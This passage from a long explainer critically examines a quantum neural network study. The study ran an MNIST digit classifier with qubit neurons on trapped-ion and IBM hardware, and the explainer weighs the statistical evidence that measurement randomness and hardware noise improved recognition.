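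Combining the two kinds of randomness gave the study's lowest error rate, 4.63%, at *a* ≈ 0.464 and *g* = 9π/19. At these settings, the neurons can enter superpositions and become entangled with their helpers. But this *g* is so close to π/2 that the helper's result would be wrong for only about 0.2% of neurons in a definite state, so nearly all the randomness came from *a*. The improvement over 4.72% is nine images out of 10,000, and Barney and colleagues picked the best of many combinations, so it is very weak evidence that the helpers improved anything.

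### Randomness in training and randomness in use

Measurement randomness changes which weights the program ends up with during training, but it can change only the answers once the network is in use.

Barney and colleagues attribute the gain in their simulations to training. They picture the cost as a landscape in which each position is a possible set of weights. Gradient descent moves downhill and can end in a valley, or local minimum, where the network does well on the training images but badly on new ones. Random activations vary the updates, which can carry the weights out of such a valley and into a better one. Another, simpler explanation is that training favours weights that can tolerate flipped neurons. If the network classifies an image correctly only when every neuron gives one particular result, any flip raises the cost.

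The paper compares the escape from a valley to quantum tunnelling, in which a particle passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. The comparison is loose because the weights are ordinary numbers in an ordinary computer, and random activations from any source would disturb the updates in the same way.

None of this explains how randomness would help the network once it is trained. Each shot is a single pass through the layers, and the next shot starts again from the image. A trained network therefore does not search for its answer in the way UMD Physics describes, where it mistakes a sloppy seven for a one and keeps that answer until some randomness changes it.

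Randomness during use can help for a different reason, because the sign rule discards the size of *x* and repeated random shots recover some of that information. At *a* = 0.5, a neuron with *x* = 0.6 has an average activation of 1, while one with *x* = 0.2 has an average of 0.59. Over many shots, neurons with weak preactivations therefore have less influence than those with strong ones.

Suppose that three equally weighted neurons in the last hidden layer decide between the right digit and one rival, and that an activation of +1 favours the right digit. One neuron has *x* = 0.6 and the other two have *x* = −0.05. The deterministic network counts one vote for the right digit and two against, so it always gets the image wrong. At *a* = 0.5, each of the two weak neurons gives +1 in about 42% of shots. The network picks the right digit whenever at least one of them gives +1, which happens in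 about 67% of shots, so a vote over 15 shots is right about 91% of the time.

But if the two weak neurons favour the right digit and the strong one favours a wrong digit, the deterministic network is correct and the random one is usually wrong. Randomness during use therefore improves the overall recognition rate only if strong preactivations are more reliable than weak ones often enough to outweigh these errors.

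The test with the network trained at *a* = 0.5 comes closest to isolating this effect, because both versions used the same weights. The random version made fewer errors, but all the error rates in Barney's graph of the comparison differ by less than two percentage points. The weights had also adapted to randomness during training, which may have put the deterministic version at a disadvantage. Barney and colleagues do not report the opposite case, a network trained at *a* = 0 and then used with *a* above zero.

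This gap matters for the hardware experiment, because Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues do not state which value of *a* they used in training. Barney's thesis does not state it either. There are three possibilities:

- If they trained one set of weights at *a* = 0 and used it throughout, any gain at *a* = 0.5 on an error-free machine comes entirely from randomness during use.
- If they trained one set at *a* = 0.5, the runs at *a* = 0 used weights adapted to randomness that was no longer there. A network trained to be deterministic might have done better.
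- If they trained a new set for each value of *a*, as in the simulations, a gain could come from better weights, from randomness during use, or from both.

The paper refers to "the trained neural net" in the singular, which suggests one set of weights but does not settle the matter.

Overfitting is also a less likely explanation for any gain in the hardware experiment. That network's layers are much smaller, so it has only about 13,000 weights. Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues say they trained it on MNIST and do not mention a reduced training set. If they used all 60,000 images, there were more than four images for every weight, which would make the network far less able to memorise its examples than the simulated networks were.

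## How the trained network ran on ions and on IBM's processors

Training produced a list of weights stored on an ordinary computer. The team then classified images by alternating between that computer and a quantum machine. The computer did the arithmetic between layers, and the quantum machine rotated and measured the qubits that served as hidden neurons.

### One image, step by step

One shot of an image goes like this:

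1. The ordinary computer uses the pixel values to calculate the preactivations of the 16 neurons in the first hidden layer.
2. It converts each preactivation into an angle with the formula from the neuron design.
3. Control electronics translate the angles into pulses of microwaves or laser light, which rotate the qubits.
4. The machine measures the qubits and returns 16 results, which the ordinary computer records as activations.
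5. From these activations it works out 16 new angles for the second layer, and the machine rotates and measures again. The third layer follows in the same way.
6. The ordinary computer calculates ten scores from the last 16 activations and picks the digit with the highest score.

Each shot produces a single digit. In their test on a sample of images, Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues ran ten shots per image and used the ordinary computer to count the majority vote.

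For each layer, the two computers exchange only 16 angles in one direction and 16 bits in the other. The 16 bits measured from the first layer are all the information the rest of the network receives about the image.

### How the work divides

The network's three layers of 16 qubits should all be hidden layers, because only hidden neurons are qubits in the design by Barney and colleagues. The hardware paper does not state the size of the input, but if the network takes all 28 by 28 pixels of an MNIST image, one shot requires the following work:

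| Step | Multiplications by a weight | Rotations | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels to first hidden layer | 784 × 16 = 12,544 | 16 | 16 |
| First to second hidden layer | 16 × 16 = 256 | 16 | 16 |
| Second to third hidden layer | 16 × 16 = 256 | 16 | 16 |
| Third hidden layer to scores | 16 × 10 = 160 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13,216 | 48 | 48 |

The ordinary computer does about 275 multiplications for every rotation, but it can avoid some of them. The hidden activations are all +1 or −1, so each of the last 672 multiplications amounts to adding or subtracting a weight. The first layer's preactivations are the same in every shot of an image, so a program needs to calculate them only once per image.

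A bigger network of this type would not increase the quantum machine's share of the work. Doubling the width of the hidden layers doubles the number of rotations but quadruples the number of weights between one hidden layer and the next. The much larger network that Barney and colleagues simulated would need 1,536 rotations per shot and about 606 multiplications for each rotation.

*Researchers Explore How Quantum Computers—and Their Errors—May Enhance AI* (2026), a news article from RQS, a quantum-simulation institute to which Galitski, Green and Linke belong, describes the team as using quantum computers "to run a simple neural network". The quantum computers carried out only the last step of the activation function, which turns an angle into +1 or −1, and never held the weights or the image. The network could still be called complete, because every hidden neuron in all three layers was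 a real qubit and the process went from an image to a digit.

At *a* = 0, even that step gives the ordinary computer no new information. To determine whether a qubit should end in state 0 or 1, it must already have computed the sign of the preactivation, and that sign is the activation. An error-free quantum machine would just return the same value.

### Why a single qubit is enough

Describing a general state of 16 qubits takes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 numbers, because the qubits can be entangled. In the Maryland network, each rotation acts on one qubit and no operation links two of them, so 16 angles describe a whole layer. Physicists call such a circuit separable. Once the angles are fixed, the chance of any pattern of results is the product of the chances for the individual neurons:

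P(*d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*₁₆) = P(*d*₁) × P(*d*₂) × … × P(*d*₁₆).

If one neuron has a 0.79 chance of giving +1 and another has a 0.35 chance, both give +1 in about 28% of shots. This is true whether two qubits represent the neurons side by side or one qubit represents the first neuron and then the second.

The neurons within a layer can run in any order, but the layers have to run in sequence because each angle in the second layer depends on all 16 results from the first. A machine with 16 qubits can therefore complete a shot in three rounds of rotation and measurement. A machine with one qubit needs 48 rounds and uses the ordinary computer to store the earlier results.

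The number of qubits can still affect the errors. On a chip, each qubit has its own error rates, so one neuron may be less reliable than another because of the qubit it runs on. With a single qubit, every neuron runs on the same hardware and there are no neighbouring qubits to disturb it, but any slow drift in the controls will affect later neurons more than earlier ones.

### One continuous circuit or three separate runs

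Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues draw the network as a single circuit with a measurement after each layer. A machine could run it that way, keeping the qubits in place while fast electronics compute the next angles. It could also end the run after each layer and start the next layer with freshly prepared qubits.

The team does not state which method it used, but separate runs seem more likely. The team writes that "entanglement and mid-circuit measurement" would have to be added to make the network a stricter test of quantum devices, and that the main obstacle to larger designs is the difficulty of measuring and feeding back results during a circuit. These remarks are not conclusive, because mid-circuit measurement can also mean measuring some qubits while the others continue through the circuit, which this network never does.

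The readout also makes it physically necessary to prepare an ion again before using it as the next neuron. It makes an ion in state 1 glow and in the process spreads it over three neighbouring energy levels, only one of which is state 1.

With fresh qubits, the control program must either use the first-layer angle formula throughout or first flip every qubit whose last result was −1.

A misreading also spreads further in a continuous circuit than in separate runs. Suppose the machine reads a qubit in state 1 as 0. In both methods, the next layer receives +1 instead of −1. In a continuous circuit, but not in separate runs, the ordinary computer also chooses the qubit's next angle for the wrong starting state, so the rotation ends 180° away from where it should. At *a* = 0, the neuron that the qubit represents in the next layer is then certain to be wrong too, unless another error cancels the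 first or the misreading has changed the sign of that neuron's preactivation.

Either way, the network does not suit the usual way of using a cloud quantum computer, which is to submit one circuit and have it run thousands of times. Only the first layer has the same angles in every shot of an image, because the angles of the second and third layers depend on the results just measured. For 55 images with ten shots each, one value of *a* needs 55 different circuits for the first layer and up to 550 for each of the other two. With separate runs, a user could still submit the whole sample in three batches, one per layer.

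### The trapped ions

For a full description of their ion-trap system, the team refers readers to *Demonstration of a small programmable quantum computer with atomic qubits* (Debnath, Linke, Monroe and colleagues, 2016), which presented an earlier Maryland computer with five ions in a row. Software could program that computer to run any sequence of operations from a universal set, meaning a set from which one can build every quantum algorithm. The neural network needed only the simplest of these operations, and the team held one or three ions at a time.

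The ions are atoms of ytterbium-171 with one electron removed. A linear Paul trap holds them in place with steady and rapidly alternating electric fields. The nucleus and outermost electron of each ion behave like small magnets, and the ion's energy depends slightly on how the two line up. This energy difference, called hyperfine splitting, separates the two qubit states. In state 0 the total angular momentum, written *F*, is 0, and in state 1 it is 1. Both states have zero angular momentum along the magnetic field, which makes the energy gap between them insensitive to small changes in the field.

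The gap corresponds to microwaves with a frequency of about 12.6 gigahertz. In the first of the two ion set-ups, the team trapped a single ion and rotated its state with microwaves at this frequency. *Single qubit manipulation in a microfabricated surface electrode ion trap* (2013), which used the same kind of qubit in a different trap, gives an idea of the method. A microwave horn outside the vacuum chamber pointed at the ion, and a pulse of about 0.1 milliseconds took the ion all the way from state 0 to state 1. At a constant microwave strength, the angle of rotation is proportional to the pulse length, so a rotation of 54° in that trap would take about 0.03 milliseconds. Shifting the phase of the microwaves by half a cycle reverses the direction of rotation, which gives the negative angles.

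Microwaves of this frequency have a wavelength of about 2.4 centimetres, far longer than the spacing between ions in a trap, so a horn cannot target one ion without also affecting its neighbours. This limitation does not matter for a separable network, which needs only one ion.

For the second set-up, the team held three ions in the trap and used the left and right ones. It rotated their states with an ultraviolet laser at a wavelength of 355 nanometres. The frequency of this light is tens of thousands of times too high to drive the qubit directly, so the team used two beams whose frequencies differ by the qubit's own frequency, 12.6 gigahertz. An ion hit by both beams responds to this difference, in a process called a stimulated Raman transition. One beam covers the whole row and the other is split into narrow beams that each hit one ion, so an ion's state rotates only when a narrow beam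 hits it along with the wide one.

The lasers can also entangle two ions, which the microwave set-up could not do with its single ion. Ions repel one another, so moving one moves the others, and the whole row vibrates in certain patterns. To entangle two ions, the team shines light of two frequencies on each. One is near the frequency that flips the qubit and adds a unit of vibration, and the other is near the frequency that flips it and removes a unit. Together they push the ions with a force that depends on the qubits' states. The motion links the two qubits, and a well-timed pulse leaves them entangled and returns the vibration to its starting state. The network does not need this operation, called the Mølmer–Sørensen gate, but the team used it in one of its error tests.

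According to Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues, the microwave rotations are more accurate because they do not depend on the ion's motion, which causes errors in the laser rotations.

Both ion set-ups read the qubits the same way. A laser makes an ion in state 1 scatter light while an ion in state 0 stays dark, and photomultiplier tubes count the photons. A count above a chosen threshold is read as state 1. *Manipulation and Detection of a Trapped Yb+ Ion Hyperfine Qubit* (2007) illustrates the method with counts from many repetitions, sorted by the state the ion was prepared in. Errors arise when a bright ion happens to scatter too few photons, or when stray light or an unwanted change of state raises a dark ion's count above the threshold.

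In the same experiment, ytterbium qubits kept their superpositions for longer than the laboratory's microwave source stayed steady, so the experimenters had to compare one ion with another to measure how long the superpositions lasted. The Maryland network makes almost no use of this strength because it measures each qubit soon after rotating it, and a disturbance that changes only the phase between the two parts of a superposition does not alter the odds of 0 and 1. The circuits in Barney's thesis rotate the qubits about a different axis from the one in the 2025 design, but for a qubit that starts in state 0 or 1, this too changes only the phase and leaves the odds the same.

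### IBM's processors

Lakhdar-Hamina ran the network on IBM's Eagle and Heron processors over the internet, while Liu and Green collected the data from the ions. According to Barney, Galitski obtained the IBM credits that paid for the computing time.

Eagle and Heron chips have well over a hundred qubits each, far more than the 16 that the network can use at once. The qubits are transmons, small superconducting circuits in which current oscillates at microwave frequencies. The circuit's two lowest energy levels are states 0 and 1. The gap between the second and third levels differs slightly from the gap between the first two, so a pulse tuned to the first gap has little effect on the higher levels. IBM's software usually builds a rotation by an arbitrary angle from two fixed 90° pulses and sets the angle through their phases, so a neuron with a rotation of 54° takes as long as one with a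 rotation of 126°.

To read a transmon, the machine sends a microwave signal to a resonator beside it. The resonator's natural frequency shifts slightly with the qubit's state, and the returning signal shows the shift. That signal is weak and noisy, so the two states can look alike. A transmon can also fall from state 1 to state 0, which has less energy, before the reading is over. In the Maryland network, this fall turns an activation of −1 into +1.

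IBM's qubits are arranged in a heavy-hex lattice, where each has at most three direct neighbours. The paper describes the two-qubit operations as cross-resonance gates, which entangle two neighbours by driving one at the other's frequency. Eagle works this way, but Heron uses adjustable couplers between its qubits instead. Results from the two generations may therefore differ in the tests with two-qubit operations, but the graphs label both as superconducting.

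### How many errors to expect in a shot

The version of the paper in Barney's thesis gives no error rates for rotations, two-qubit operations or measurements on any of the machines, though it does describe measurement errors on superconducting devices as relatively high. IBM publishes these rates for its processors, but they vary between chips and change with every recalibration, so a reader cannot match them to the experiment without the chip's name and the date of each run.

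A rough calculation shows how measurement errors could dominate and make this network run poorly even on a machine with excellent rotations. At the one-qubit error rate of the trapped-ion machine Helios, about 2.5 per 100,000 operations, only about one shot in 800 would contain a faulty rotation. If a machine misread, for example, one qubit in 100, about 38% of shots would contain at least one misreading, because the chance of 48 correct readings in a row is 0.99⁴⁸, or 0.62. If it misread one in 1,000, another example rate, about 5% of shots would.

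Dedicated tests can measure some of these errors directly. Linke's group has worked on such methods, and Zhu (2024), in *Quantum Applications, Parallel Operations, and Noise Characterization*, tested one on a trapped-ion computer. It uses extra qubits to learn which kinds of flips an operation causes and how often, and the number of runs it needs grows only in proportion to the number of qubits. Such measurements of the Maryland set-ups would let a simulation predict how often each neuron should fail, making it easier to check the team's claim that physical noise caused its results.

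### Which machine ran which test

The team uses "No-Yes" for the borderline images that the network gets right only with measurement randomness, and "Yes-Yes" for images it gets right with or without it. Some tests also added gate pairs, each an operation followed by its inverse, which do nothing on a perfect machine but add errors on a real one.

| Test | Simulation | IBM | One ion, microwaves | Three ions, lasers |
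|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 random images, several values of *a* | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One No-Yes image, several values of *a* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| One-qubit gate pairs, No-Yes image, *a* = 0 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-qubit gate pairs, Yes-Yes image at *a* = 0 and both images at *a* = 0.5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two-qubit gate pairs, No-Yes image, *a* = 0 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

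The team tested a sample of different images only on IBM's hardware, citing limited resources for leaving out the ions. This is understandable, because at ten shots per image, 55 images require 26,400 rotations and as many measurements for each value of *a*, all of which would have to be done one after another on a single ion.

The comparison between platforms therefore uses one or two images. RQS reports that limited measurement randomness improved performance on all the platforms. For the microwave-driven ion, the evidence is a single No-Yes image, which the team had picked because randomness helped with it in simulation. The graphs in Barney's thesis show the laser-driven ions only at *a* = 0, where the network has no measurement randomness.

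## Whether measurement randomness improved digit recognition

The team tested the effect of measurement randomness in two ways. They classified a random sample of images on IBM hardware, and they tested one chosen image over a wide range of *a* on both IBM hardware and the microwave-driven ion. The random sample provides evidence about recognition in general, but it is small. The effect was much clearer for the single image, but the team chose that image because randomness helped with it in simulation.

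### The 55 random images

For the first test, the team drew 55 images at random from the MNIST test set, ran each one ten times and took a majority vote. They did this with *a* set to 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. They also ran the images through a simulator, a program that calculates what the quantum machine's operations would produce without hardware errors.

Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues report a higher recognition rate at *a* ≈ 0.5 than with the deterministic network, but they give the rates only as points on a graph. The graph's vertical scale runs from 70% to 100%. If all the points are on the scale, every run got between 39 and 55 images right, so no two settings differ by more than 16 images. The abstract of the journal version, *Benchmarking a Tunable Quantum Neural Network on Trapped-Ion and Superconducting Hardware*, repeats that moderate values of *a* improve classification,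 without giving a rate or a number of images.

The team also writes that the results broadly agree with the 2025 simulations, in which Barney and colleagues found the lowest error rate at *a* ≈ 0.316. That value falls between two of the hardware test's settings, 0.2 and 0.5, but the closeness means little because the same *a* can have different effects in networks with different weights. It is more meaningful that accuracy rises at moderate *a* and falls at large *a* in both studies.

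### How much 55 images can show

Each image is worth 1.8 percentage points of the recognition rate. If a network reads a share *p* of all digits correctly, its rate on *n* random images typically misses *p* by the standard error,

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 55, this is 5.4 percentage points. About two-thirds of samples this size would give a rate within 5.4 points of the true one, and about 95% would give a rate within 10.6 points. A network that correctly identifies 80% of all digits could easily score 75% or 85% on a sample of 55.

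Suppose the network got 44 of the 55 images right at *a* = 0 and 49 right at *a* = 0.5, a gain of 9.1 percentage points. If the team had drawn a separate sample for each setting, the standard error of the gain would be 6.8 points, and chance could plausibly produce a gain of this size.

The team used the same images at both settings, which makes the comparison more informative. An unusually easy sample would raise both rates and leave the difference between them much the same. The difference comes entirely from images that the network gets right at one setting and wrong at the other. These include the No-Yes images, which go from wrong to right, and there may also be some that go from right to wrong, which the team doesn't name but which could be called Yes-No images.

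With *g* No-Yes images and *l* Yes-No images, the gain is (*g* − *l*)/55 and its standard error is approximately

√(*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²/55) / 55.

The same gain of five images can therefore be fairly strong or quite weak evidence, depending on how many answers changed:

| No-Yes images | Yes-No images | Standard error of the gain | Chance of a split at least this uneven if both changes were equally likely |
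|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3.9 points | 6% |
| 6 | 1 | 4.7 points | 13% |
| 8 | 3 | 5.9 points | 23% |
| 10 | 5 | 6.9 points | 30% |

The last column treats each changed answer as a coin toss. The probability that five tosses all land the same way is 2 × (½)⁵, or about 6%. Scientists often require a probability below 5%, which would take at least six No-Yes images and no Yes-No images. In the bottom row, so many answers have changed that using the same images no longer helps.

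These counts are only examples, because the team does not report how many images changed in each direction. It had the data to do so, since calculating a recognition rate requires checking the answer for every image.

Repeating the test could also give different rates for the same images. If the right digit has a 60% chance in each shot and one other digit has the remaining 40%, the right digit loses a ten-shot vote about 27% of the time, with ties settled at random. A few images like this could easily change the number of correctly recognized images by one or two from one run to the next.

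Picking out the best setting is also risky, because the highest of six rates with *a* above zero will often beat the rate at *a* = 0 by luck. A smooth rise and fall over several settings is more convincing than one high point, but less so than it looks, because an image that becomes readable at *a* = 0.2 will often still be readable at 0.5. A sample with unusually many No-Yes images would therefore raise several neighbouring points together, and it would do so on both the IBM curve and the simulated one, since both used the same images. The agreement between the curves is good evidence that the hardware behaves roughly like the simulation, but little evidence that randomness would help on other images.

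If the gain from randomness was similar to that in the 2025 simulations, 55 images were too few to detect it reliably. When Barney and colleagues simulated one set of weights with and without randomness, the error rates differed by less than two percentage points, or about one image in 55. When they trained a separate network for each value of *a*, the best one beat the deterministic one by at most 5.3 points, or fewer than three images in 55. If randomness corrected the network's answer for 4% of all images and spoiled it for 2%, for example, the team would need about 600 images for the expected gain to be twice its standard error. Randomness may have a larger effect in a network with only 16 neurons per layer, because each flipped neuron makes up a larger share of its layer.

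Limited resources justify a small sample on quantum hardware, but an ordinary computer could have run this network on all 10,000 test images. Ten shots of each image take about 1.3 billion multiplications for each value of *a*, which a laptop can do in seconds. At a recognition rate of 80%, the standard error would then be only 0.4 percentage points. That would show fairly precisely whether measurement randomness helps these particular weights on an error-free machine. The paper reports no such run for the 16-neuron network.

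### The small lead of the hardware over the simulation

At settings up to *a* = 0.5, IBM's recognition rates were slightly higher than the simulated ones. Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is within the error bars but write that it "can only be attributed to physical noise". They don't say whether the error bars cover the choice of images, the variation between shots, or both.

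Their explanation makes sense at *a* = 0, where only hardware errors can make IBM's answers differ from the simulated ones. At larger values of *a*, either set could be slightly more accurate by chance, even without hardware errors.

Even at *a* = 0, a small lead on 55 images is weak evidence that errors improve recognition in general. The errors may have led to one or two more correct classifications in this sample and might lead to as many wrong ones in the next. UMD Physics nevertheless presents the better-than-simulated results as a sign that noise added some useful randomness.

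The team also draws a conclusion from this test that goes beyond the data. They write that the test "explicitly verifies" that quantum uncertainty can act like the noise that developers add during training. Adding that noise is a form of regularization, the general term for methods that reduce overfitting. But the hardware test added randomness to a network that was already trained. To show regularization, the team would have to train networks with and without randomness and compare how well they recognize new images. The 2025 simulations made this comparison, but the hardware paper does not report one.

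### Image 6929

In the second test, the team varied *a* from 0 to 5 for a single image, number 6929, on IBM hardware, on the microwave-driven ion and in simulation. The recognition rate here is the share of shots that give the right digit, with no majority vote.

The deterministic network always gets this image wrong, but physical noise produced some correct answers on both machines even at *a* = 0. As *a* increased, the rate of correct answers rose steeply to nearly 100% on the ion machine and about 90% on IBM's hardware. On both machines, the rate peaked slightly at *a* ≈ 0.5, then leveled off, and fell at larger values.

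The team does not state how many shots they took at each setting in this test. If they again took ten, the difference between 90% and 100% is a single shot, and a machine with a true rate of 90% would get all ten right about 35% of the time. In that case, the ion's lead over IBM and the slight peak could easily be due to chance. The overall rise is harder to attribute to chance, at least on the ion, where the rate at *a* = 0 was only 10%.

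A rate close to 100% is surprising at first, because measurement randomness flips a neuron from its deterministic value at most half the time. If only one neuron were random, the network would still give its usual wrong answer in at least half of all shots.

The explanation must involve several neurons. Let *q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*₄₈ be the chances that the 48 neurons give their deterministic values, with each chance calculated for the preactivations of the deterministic network. On an error-free machine, the probability that all of them do so in the same shot is the product of these chances. The network then gives its deterministic answer, which is wrong for this image, so

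recognition rate ≤ 1 − *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*₄₈.

Each *q* is at least one half, so the rate can be at most about 94% with four random neurons and 97% with five. Most random neurons will be less balanced than an even split. If each keeps its deterministic value with probability 0.8, a rate of 95% requires at least 14 of them.

In an ideal run, randomness can make the network classify image 6929 correctly in nearly every shot only if many of its neurons are uncertain and most of the likely combinations of their outputs lead to the right digit. The deterministic network always produces the same combination for this image, and that combination leads to the wrong digit. It may still be the single most likely combination, just as all heads is the most likely result for ten coins that each slightly favour heads, even though most tosses of the ten will include some tails.

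The formula for the qubit neuron also suggests why the rate levels off before it falls. The table shows the chance that a neuron keeps its deterministic value, for three example preactivations:

| Size of the preactivation | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 2 | *a* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |

The weakest neuron is already fairly close to a fair coin at *a* = 0.5, so raising *a* changes it little. The strongest is still completely reliable at *a* = 2. Over a range of settings, the weak neurons can therefore vary enough to avoid the bad combination while the strong ones still carry information about the digit. At *a* = 5, even the strongest neuron is wrong about one time in five, and the right digit begins to lose its lead. The team does not publish the preactivations for image 6929, so the table's numbers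 illustrate the pattern but do not reproduce the measured curve.

### Why this image cannot measure the overall gain

Two networks can each read 90% of digits correctly but make different mistakes. Someone could then make either network look better by picking an image that only that network reads correctly, even though the two are equally good overall.

The team chose image 6929 because the simulated network got it wrong at *a* = 0 and right at higher values, so the simulated curve was certain to rise. On the machines, physical noise could have hidden the effect, so the sweep is useful evidence that the hardware follows the simulation for this image. But it doesn't show how often randomness helps. With a Yes-No image, the recognition rate on the same machines should have fallen as *a* increased, and that result would have matched the simulation just as well.

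Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues call the image "representative", but at most it represents the No-Yes images. They do not state how many such images they found or how they picked this one. They also write that the No-Yes images are the source of the improvement in the 55-image test. This is true by definition, because an image can add to the gain only by going from wrong to right. The size of the improvement also depends on the images that randomness spoils:

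overall gain = share of No-Yes images − share of Yes-No images.

If the network recognizes 3% of the images only with measurement randomness and 1% only without it, randomness raises the recognition rate by two percentage points. If both shares are 3%, the rate does not change, although someone looking for images recognized only with randomness would still find 300 among the 10,000 test images.

The team never counts the Yes-No images separately, but the rates for the 55 images include these losses, so the gain near *a* = 0.5 is a net gain. Where the rate falls below its value at *a* = 0, the Yes-No images must outnumber the No-Yes ones.

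The choice of image also weakens the statement by UMD Physics that limited measurement randomness improved performance on all the platforms. For the ions, the only evidence is image 6929, which supports the narrower claim that a trapped-ion machine reproduced an improvement the simulation had already found for one image. UMD Physics mentions that the repeated experiments used an image the network had misidentified without added randomness, but it does not explain that this choice made an improvement likely.

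A fairer test need not take much more time on the ions. The team could first simulate all 10,000 images and count the No-Yes and Yes-No images, then run ten random images from each group on the hardware. At ten shots per image, this would take 9,600 rotations for each value of *a*, about a third of what the 55-image test required. The simulation would give the overall gain on an error-free machine, and the ion runs would show whether real hardware follows it both when randomness helps and when it harms. The sample would also need to include a few Yes-Yes images, since physical noise might spoil answers that the simulation always gets right.

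## What the machines' own errors did to the answers

At *a* = 0, an error-free machine would misclassify image 6929 in every shot. But the microwave-driven ion classified it correctly in 10% of shots, and IBM's hardware did so in up to 50%. Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues attribute both results to physical noise, the only possible source of variation at this setting.

The rates imply a minimum number of errors. A shot can give the right digit only if at least one of its 48 neurons fails. If each neuron fails independently with probability *e*, the share of shots with at least one failure is

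1 − (1 − *e*)⁴⁸.

This share reaches 10% when *e* is about 0.2%, and 50% when *e* is about 1.4%. The true error rates were probably higher, since some errors must have left the answer wrong. The 1.4% is an average, so a few bad qubits on the IBM chip could account for most of it.

The ion's answers at *a* = 0 were not random, although random guessing among ten digits would also be right 10% of the time. Noise strong enough to scramble the network at *a* = 0 would scramble it at higher settings too, and the same ion gave the correct digit in nearly every shot at *a* ≈ 0.5. Most of the wrong answers at *a* = 0 were probably the network's usual wrong digit, although the team does not report which wrong digits appeared.

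The right digit would almost always lose a majority vote if it came up 10% of the time, and it would have only even odds if it came up 50% of the time against a single rival.

### How one misreading can change the digit

Each neuron's result enters all 16 weighted sums in the next layer. If the machine misreads a neuron's qubit, each of those sums changes by twice the weight connecting that neuron to the one in the next layer.

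Suppose a second-layer neuron should output +1, but the machine misreads it as −1. A third-layer neuron, C, has a preactivation of 0.4 and gives the misread neuron a weight of 0.3. The error lowers C's preactivation by 0.6 to −0.2, so C also changes from +1 to −1. Suppose too that without the error the wrong digit would score 2.1 and the right one 1.9, and that C's output weights are 0.25 for the wrong digit and −0.05 for the right one. If no other third-layer neuron flips, the wrong digit's score falls to 1.6 and the right digit's rises to 2.0, so the misreading corrects the answer.

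An error in the first layer can spread through two more layers in this way, while an error in the last hidden layer changes only the scores. The machine can misread a neuron with a preactivation of 5 as easily as one with a preactivation of 0.01, whereas measurement randomness flips only neurons whose preactivations are smaller than *a*.

### Two nearby minima or one deep one

The team uses the physics of magnets to explain why image 6929 is so sensitive to errors. A spin is a tiny magnet that points up or down, much as a hidden neuron gives +1 or −1. *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks* (2025) describes how to build a system of spins from a feed-forward network, which passes information only from input to output. The system's energy depends on pairs of connected spins and governs how often each spin flips at random. The energy is at a minimum when flipping any single spin would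 raise it. The Maryland team cites an earlier paper by Barney, Winer and Galitski, *Neural Networks as Spin Models* (2024), for the energy landscape of a trained network.

In the team's account, an ambiguous image has two minima close together, one for the wrong digit and one for the right digit. The deterministic network always ends up in the wrong one, but physical noise sometimes moves it to the right one. A clear image has a single deep minimum, so small disturbances don't change the answer. *Benchmarking a Tunable Quantum Neural Network on Trapped-Ion and Superconducting Hardware* cautiously describes the results in its abstract as "consistent with fluctuations between nearby minima".

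The spin picture does not fit the network's operation very well. Spins can keep flipping until they settle into an energy minimum, but a neuron in the Maryland network takes its value once, from the layer before it, and keeps it. The energy in a spin model also depends on how each neuron matches the neurons it feeds into, so flipping a neuron might lower the total energy even when its own preactivation favours its present value. The pattern the network produces therefore need not be a minimum. The team does not calculate an energy for image 6929 or show that it has two minima.

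The main support for this picture is that the team saw no such sensitivity on Yes-Yes images at *a* = 0. This shows that some answers survive errors that overturn others. But the contrast is largely a result of the team sorting the images by whether measurement randomness changed the simulated answer. Physical noise also flips neurons, so the two kinds of image were likely to respond differently.

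An ordinary computer could quickly test the two-minima picture by running image 6929 through the deterministic network with each of the 48 neurons flipped in turn, and then with each of the 1,128 pairs flipped. If the picture is right, many of these flips should lead to the correct digit and few to any third digit. The same flips should hardly ever change the answer for a Yes-Yes image. The test would also help explain IBM's 50%, which requires a large share of the erroneous shots to end on one particular digit out of nine.

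### Adding errors on purpose

The team also deliberately increased the physical noise by inserting pairs of gates after each layer. Any change in the recognition rate larger than chance would explain must come from errors in the added operations or from the extra time they take. If every neuron's qubit goes through 20 one-qubit pairs, a shot contains 1,920 extra operations, compared with 48 rotations in the plain network.

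Gate pairs magnify only some kinds of error. If a badly calibrated pulse always turns the qubit by 91° instead of 90°, a reverse pulse with the same fault turns it back by 91°, and the errors cancel. Random variations from pulse to pulse do build up, as do disturbances that occur between the two halves of a pair. For instance, a phase disturbance has no effect on a qubit in state 0 or 1, but if it occurs after the first half of a pair has put the qubit in a superposition, the second half can turn it into a flip.

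The results at *a* = 0 for a No-Yes image differed sharply between the machines:

| Added operations | Trapped ions | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% correct with microwaves | Up to 50% correct |
| One-qubit pairs | Clear jump at around 20 pairs | Almost steady decline |
| Two-qubit pairs | Sharp rise after one pair, down to 10% after five | Slight rise |

A sudden jump at 20 one-qubit pairs is a little odd, because independent errors should raise the rate gradually from the first pair. Perhaps each pair leaves a small rotation in the same direction. If 1° were left over per pair, the qubit would be off by 5° after five pairs and by 20° after 20. The measured result would then flip in about 0.2% of cases after five pairs and 3% after 20. Over 48 neurons, the share of shots with at least one flip would climb from about 9% to 77%. Or the team may have taken too few shots to see the rate rising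 earlier.

The added one-qubit noise did not notably improve the network's rate of correct answers on the Yes-Yes image. Lakhdar-Hamina and colleagues take this as further support for their picture, but the network already reads such an image correctly, so the rate had almost no room to rise. The relevant result is that it did not fall much. At *a* = 0.5, the extra pairs made little difference to the results for either image on the trapped-ion computer. This is easy to understand for the No-Yes image, because measurement randomness had already moved the network away from its usual wrong answer.

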